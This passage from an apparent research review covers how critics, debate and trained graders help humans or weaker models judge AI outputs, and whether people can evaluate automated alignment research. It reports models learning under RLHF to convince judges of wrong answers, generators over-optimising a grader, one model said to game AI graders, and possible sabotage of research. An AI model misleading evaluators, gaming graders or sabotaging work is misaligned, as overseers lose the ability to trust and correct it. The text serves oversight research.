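A critic can also change how hard people look. Let d be the critic's detection rate, c the chance that the person believes a correct critique, and u the chance that the person finds the flaw unaided when the critic hasn't named it. The person then catches the flaw with probability

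dc + (1 − d)u.

Suppose people working alone catch 40% of flaws, and believe 90% of correct critiques. With a critic that detects 60% of flaws, they catch 70%. If a clean report from the critic makes them relax, so that they catch only 10% of the flaws it misses, their total drops to 58%, which is still better than working alone. If the flaws then become subtler and the critic detects only 30%, people who keep looking catch 55%, while those who relax catch 34%, fewer than they would have caught without a critic. In practice, they would also find fewer of the subtler flaws unaided. Over-reliance is therefore easy to overlook while the critic detects most flaws, and does more harm as its detection rate falls.

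### Trials with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, using outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and programming. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at either task. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

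If half of the model's answers were wrong, an increase of 24.1 points would mean about 120 more accepted errors per 1,000 answers. The researchers used a standard training procedure and did not ask the model to mislead anyone. They also tried a type of probe that can detect deliberately planted deception, but it didn't generalize to these errors.

The models are old, and the judges had little time and no critic. The result therefore shows how much a critic may have to improve human judgement, but not whether it can.

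In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested two ways of combining people with AI to check factual claims in AI outputs. The first used the AI's rating where the AI was confident and a person's rating elsewhere, which was more accurate than using the AI or people alone. The second gave people an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

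A critique includes a verdict as well as an explanation, which is a problem because a reviewer can accept the verdict without checking it. In CriticGPT's comment on the `/safedir` function, the verdict is that the code is insecure. If the comment only suggested opening `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, the reviewer would see the result and draw the conclusion themselves. Not every flaw has such a test, and flaws that remain in a solution selected from many samples are less likely to have one.

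Dividing the work by the AI's confidence also has a drawback. As the AI improves, people see fewer cases, and those are the ones where the AI can help least. People also never see the cases where the AI confidently misses a flaw.

Access to evidence also seems to explain much of debate's success with human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the models could quote but the judge couldn't read. People picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain must have come from the quotations.

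Someone reviewing code can already see all of it, so a critic can direct their attention to a line but can't reveal hidden text. This may partly explain why critiques made no significant difference in CriticGPT's trial on competitive programming problems.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which seems to be the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. This is probably because Wen and colleagues' model had no opponent. Persuasive skill helps whoever is speaking, but in a debate it can help the honest side more, since that side has better material. A critic acts as such an opponent if it can find something to say against the solution.

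### Trials with models as judges

Replacing the human with a weaker model makes it easy to vary the strength of each side. But a model may not get bored, hurried or deferential the way a person does, so we learn more from these trials about the flaws than about the human.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied both the generator and the checker, using 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Checkers detected the errors of weak generators more easily than those of strong ones. As a result, filtering solutions with the same checker helped weak generators more, and shrank the performance gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one by 75.5%.

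Better problem-solvers were generally better checkers. But in some cases a strong checker had little advantage over a weak one, because neither improved the results much. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger checker will make up for a larger generator. The models tested are now small and old, and they gave verdicts without having to persuade anyone. Still, Iyengar's finding that false acceptances rise with the generator's ability is consistent with this conclusion.

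#### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested persuasion by having a strong model propose an answer to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzle, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer and a weaker model judges whether it is right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree with the answer, so it never has to argue for something it considers false.

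The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of the answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time but score only 41%. The table shows the change in score from adding the critic. It also shows how often the judge had checked the matter for itself when its verdict was right.

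| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

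In the first three pairings, the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 points and left false rejections about the same. The gain for the large Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In the last two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by proposing that the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does alone, and that the judge has to check the critic's argument. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's argument. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

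The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but its verdicts improved as much as those of the Qwen judge, which solved 65% of its problems. The puzzles are a favourable case for assisted evaluation, though, because a proposed rule is easy to test against the examples, so confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts, and replacing the critic with a second advocate for the answer did not give the same benefit.

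When the critic did help, the judge scored within three points of the critic itself, having taken on the critic's ability and added very little. The critic mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, which a judge who follows it will also accept. On the puzzles, most errors came from adopting the proposer's framing, for example by reasoning within a proposed rule without considering a different one. On code, most came from taking shortcuts.

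As models improve and the human doesn't, the first condition becomes easier to meet because the critic becomes more capable relative to the human. The second probably becomes harder because the human understands less of the critic's points. The experiment also used ordinary answers. If the proposer had drawn a thousand samples and submitted the one the critic rated highest, the critic would have had far less to add.

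#### Keeping a weak grader up to date

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* studies the effect of training the generator on the judge's verdicts, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges* does not do. The task was to write plans for the first experiment of an alignment research project, and no program can check the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, a copy of the same model graded them, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert.

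Training against the unchanged grader at first raised the scores Opus gave the plans, then lowered them. The largest gain was 39% of the gain from training directly on Opus's scores. Regularly retraining the grader on Opus's comments on new plans produced the same gain as direct training, with a tenth as many expert gradings.

Needing only a tenth as many gradings helps a human expert with limited time, but the work is still substantial. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 gradings, so the more efficient method would need about 10,000. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

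The researchers ran the same kind of experiment on short stories with a smaller model. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores was over-optimised sooner than one that learned from the full written comments. They also tried asking for comments on the samples that were hardest for the grader, measured by how much its own scores varied or how far they were from the expert's. This worked no better than choosing samples at random. The result is weak evidence against the idea that a checker learns most from hard cases, but these graders learned from only a few examples in a prompt, and a trained critic might make better use of hard cases.

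### Judging research proposals

Assisted evaluation matters most in fields like alignment research, where people want AI to do more of the work but can't easily judge its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can judge proposals for such research. Some of the proposals addressed what research would help when a model does well on tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, but new attacks keep succeeding after deployment.

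Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions of this kind. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart after discussion, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time.

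With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of the models may have been guessing. The human labels are also uncertain. By the same calculation as for the NeurIPS committees, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of such labels would then be right about 64% of the time.

Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on these 18 pairs, or about three pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models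 could close the gap with people. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model gained consistently.

Skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of carrying out tasks, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. Given the margins, this is weak evidence about either model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but if it is right, Astra's work will be harder for other models to check.

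A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only the pairs with a large gap in scores raised it further, so the 77% figure describes the easier cases.

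TASTE tests models as discriminators, and a model that ranks proposals badly could still notice that one lacks a control group. But Elasky and colleagues' first condition requires a critic to judge better than the person it helps, and none of the models in TASTE did so on research proposals.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and they used the results to design the next ones. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much. Judging an untried plan and improving a plan from its results are evidently very different skills. A model that can only do the latter can produce a lot of research quickly while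 giving people little help in deciding whether it was worth doing.

### Can people evaluate automated alignment research?

Leike has argued since 2022 that assisted human judgement can keep up, at least for long enough. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he adds a safeguard to his plan for an AI system that does alignment research, which is that people would discard any of its work they couldn't rigorously evaluate. Suppose the system writes code that relies on some number being prime, which it can guess reliably but can't justify. A critic can point out that the evidence is missing, and the developer discards the code. The developer would also discard it if the system had been trying to plant a bug, so the rule loses some good code but lets in no bad code of this type.

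The argument works where people can recognise missing evidence. Leike also discusses a harder case, in which a system designs a drug by predicting how the body will react but can't explain its predictions. People would have to run trials, which could miss side effects that take years to appear. He replies that this may matter little in practice, since his team had struggled to produce clear examples of models detecting flaws they couldn't explain.

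By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment in general, but he had less to report on this problem. His essay *Alignment is not solved* describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. His team had spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and hadn't made much progress. They didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning.

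He still expects people to be able to follow an automated researcher about as capable as a human, because alignment research is their own field. Much of that research also has measurable results. Where the models lack judgement, he suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones.

This plan searches through many samples and a human judges the results at the end, so the process will favour some findings that look interesting for the wrong reasons. Replication removes findings due to chance, but not those the models misread the same way every time.

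A commenter on Leike's essay raises a related objection. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The commenter adds that judgement is spread throughout the work, so people can't audit it as a separate step. A model that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check all of those decisions. Leike answers the general worry by saying that research taste takes up a very small fraction of his team's time, so people could keep that part and still work much faster. Both may be right, because a decision that takes a minute can determine whether a month of work was useful, and people can make such decisions well only if they know where they occur.

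The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to say more exactly where evaluation will fail in a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people tell whether it is any good:

- Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tests.
- Normal science has no single number, but experiments and mathematics let people test each other's interpretations. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research belongs here.
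- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or a high-level safety strategy, people can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer.

He is fairly optimistic about the first two, since people have a good record of evaluating science and companies have strong reasons to solve the same problems in other fields. He worries most about conceptual research, where human disagreements persist for a very long time. He plans to automate experimental work first, then use it to test and improve oversight methods before relying on AI for conceptual research.

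TASTE shows that the boundary falls within ordinary research. Its proposals were all for experiments that nobody had run yet, so the researchers could only think and argue, and they hardly agreed before discussion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes another such problem at the end of a project, when people have to decide without knowing whether a model will misbehave once it is in use. They have to draw a conclusion from test results, measurements from inside the model and experience with weaker models, which is itself a fuzzy task. People may therefore disagree about what an experiment implies even if every step that a critic can check is sound.

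Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may trust it because professors wrote it in good faith. Researchers constantly rely on this kind of trust with colleagues, but they have much less basis for it with AI. He argues that a large team without physics training probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split the job into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. If critics stop helping people for the same reason, developers will have to rely more on evidence about the process, such as how a model behaves on tasks that people can check and what interpretability research finds inside it.

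He points out that the immediate task is much easier than his string theory example suggests, because people need to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, not far beyond it. But he treats deliberate sabotage as a further problem, because a model that sabotages research could still behave well on the tasks that people check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving even untrusted models the tasks that have a number to improve, since anyone can verify the number. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and whether a technique that works now will keep working on smarter models.
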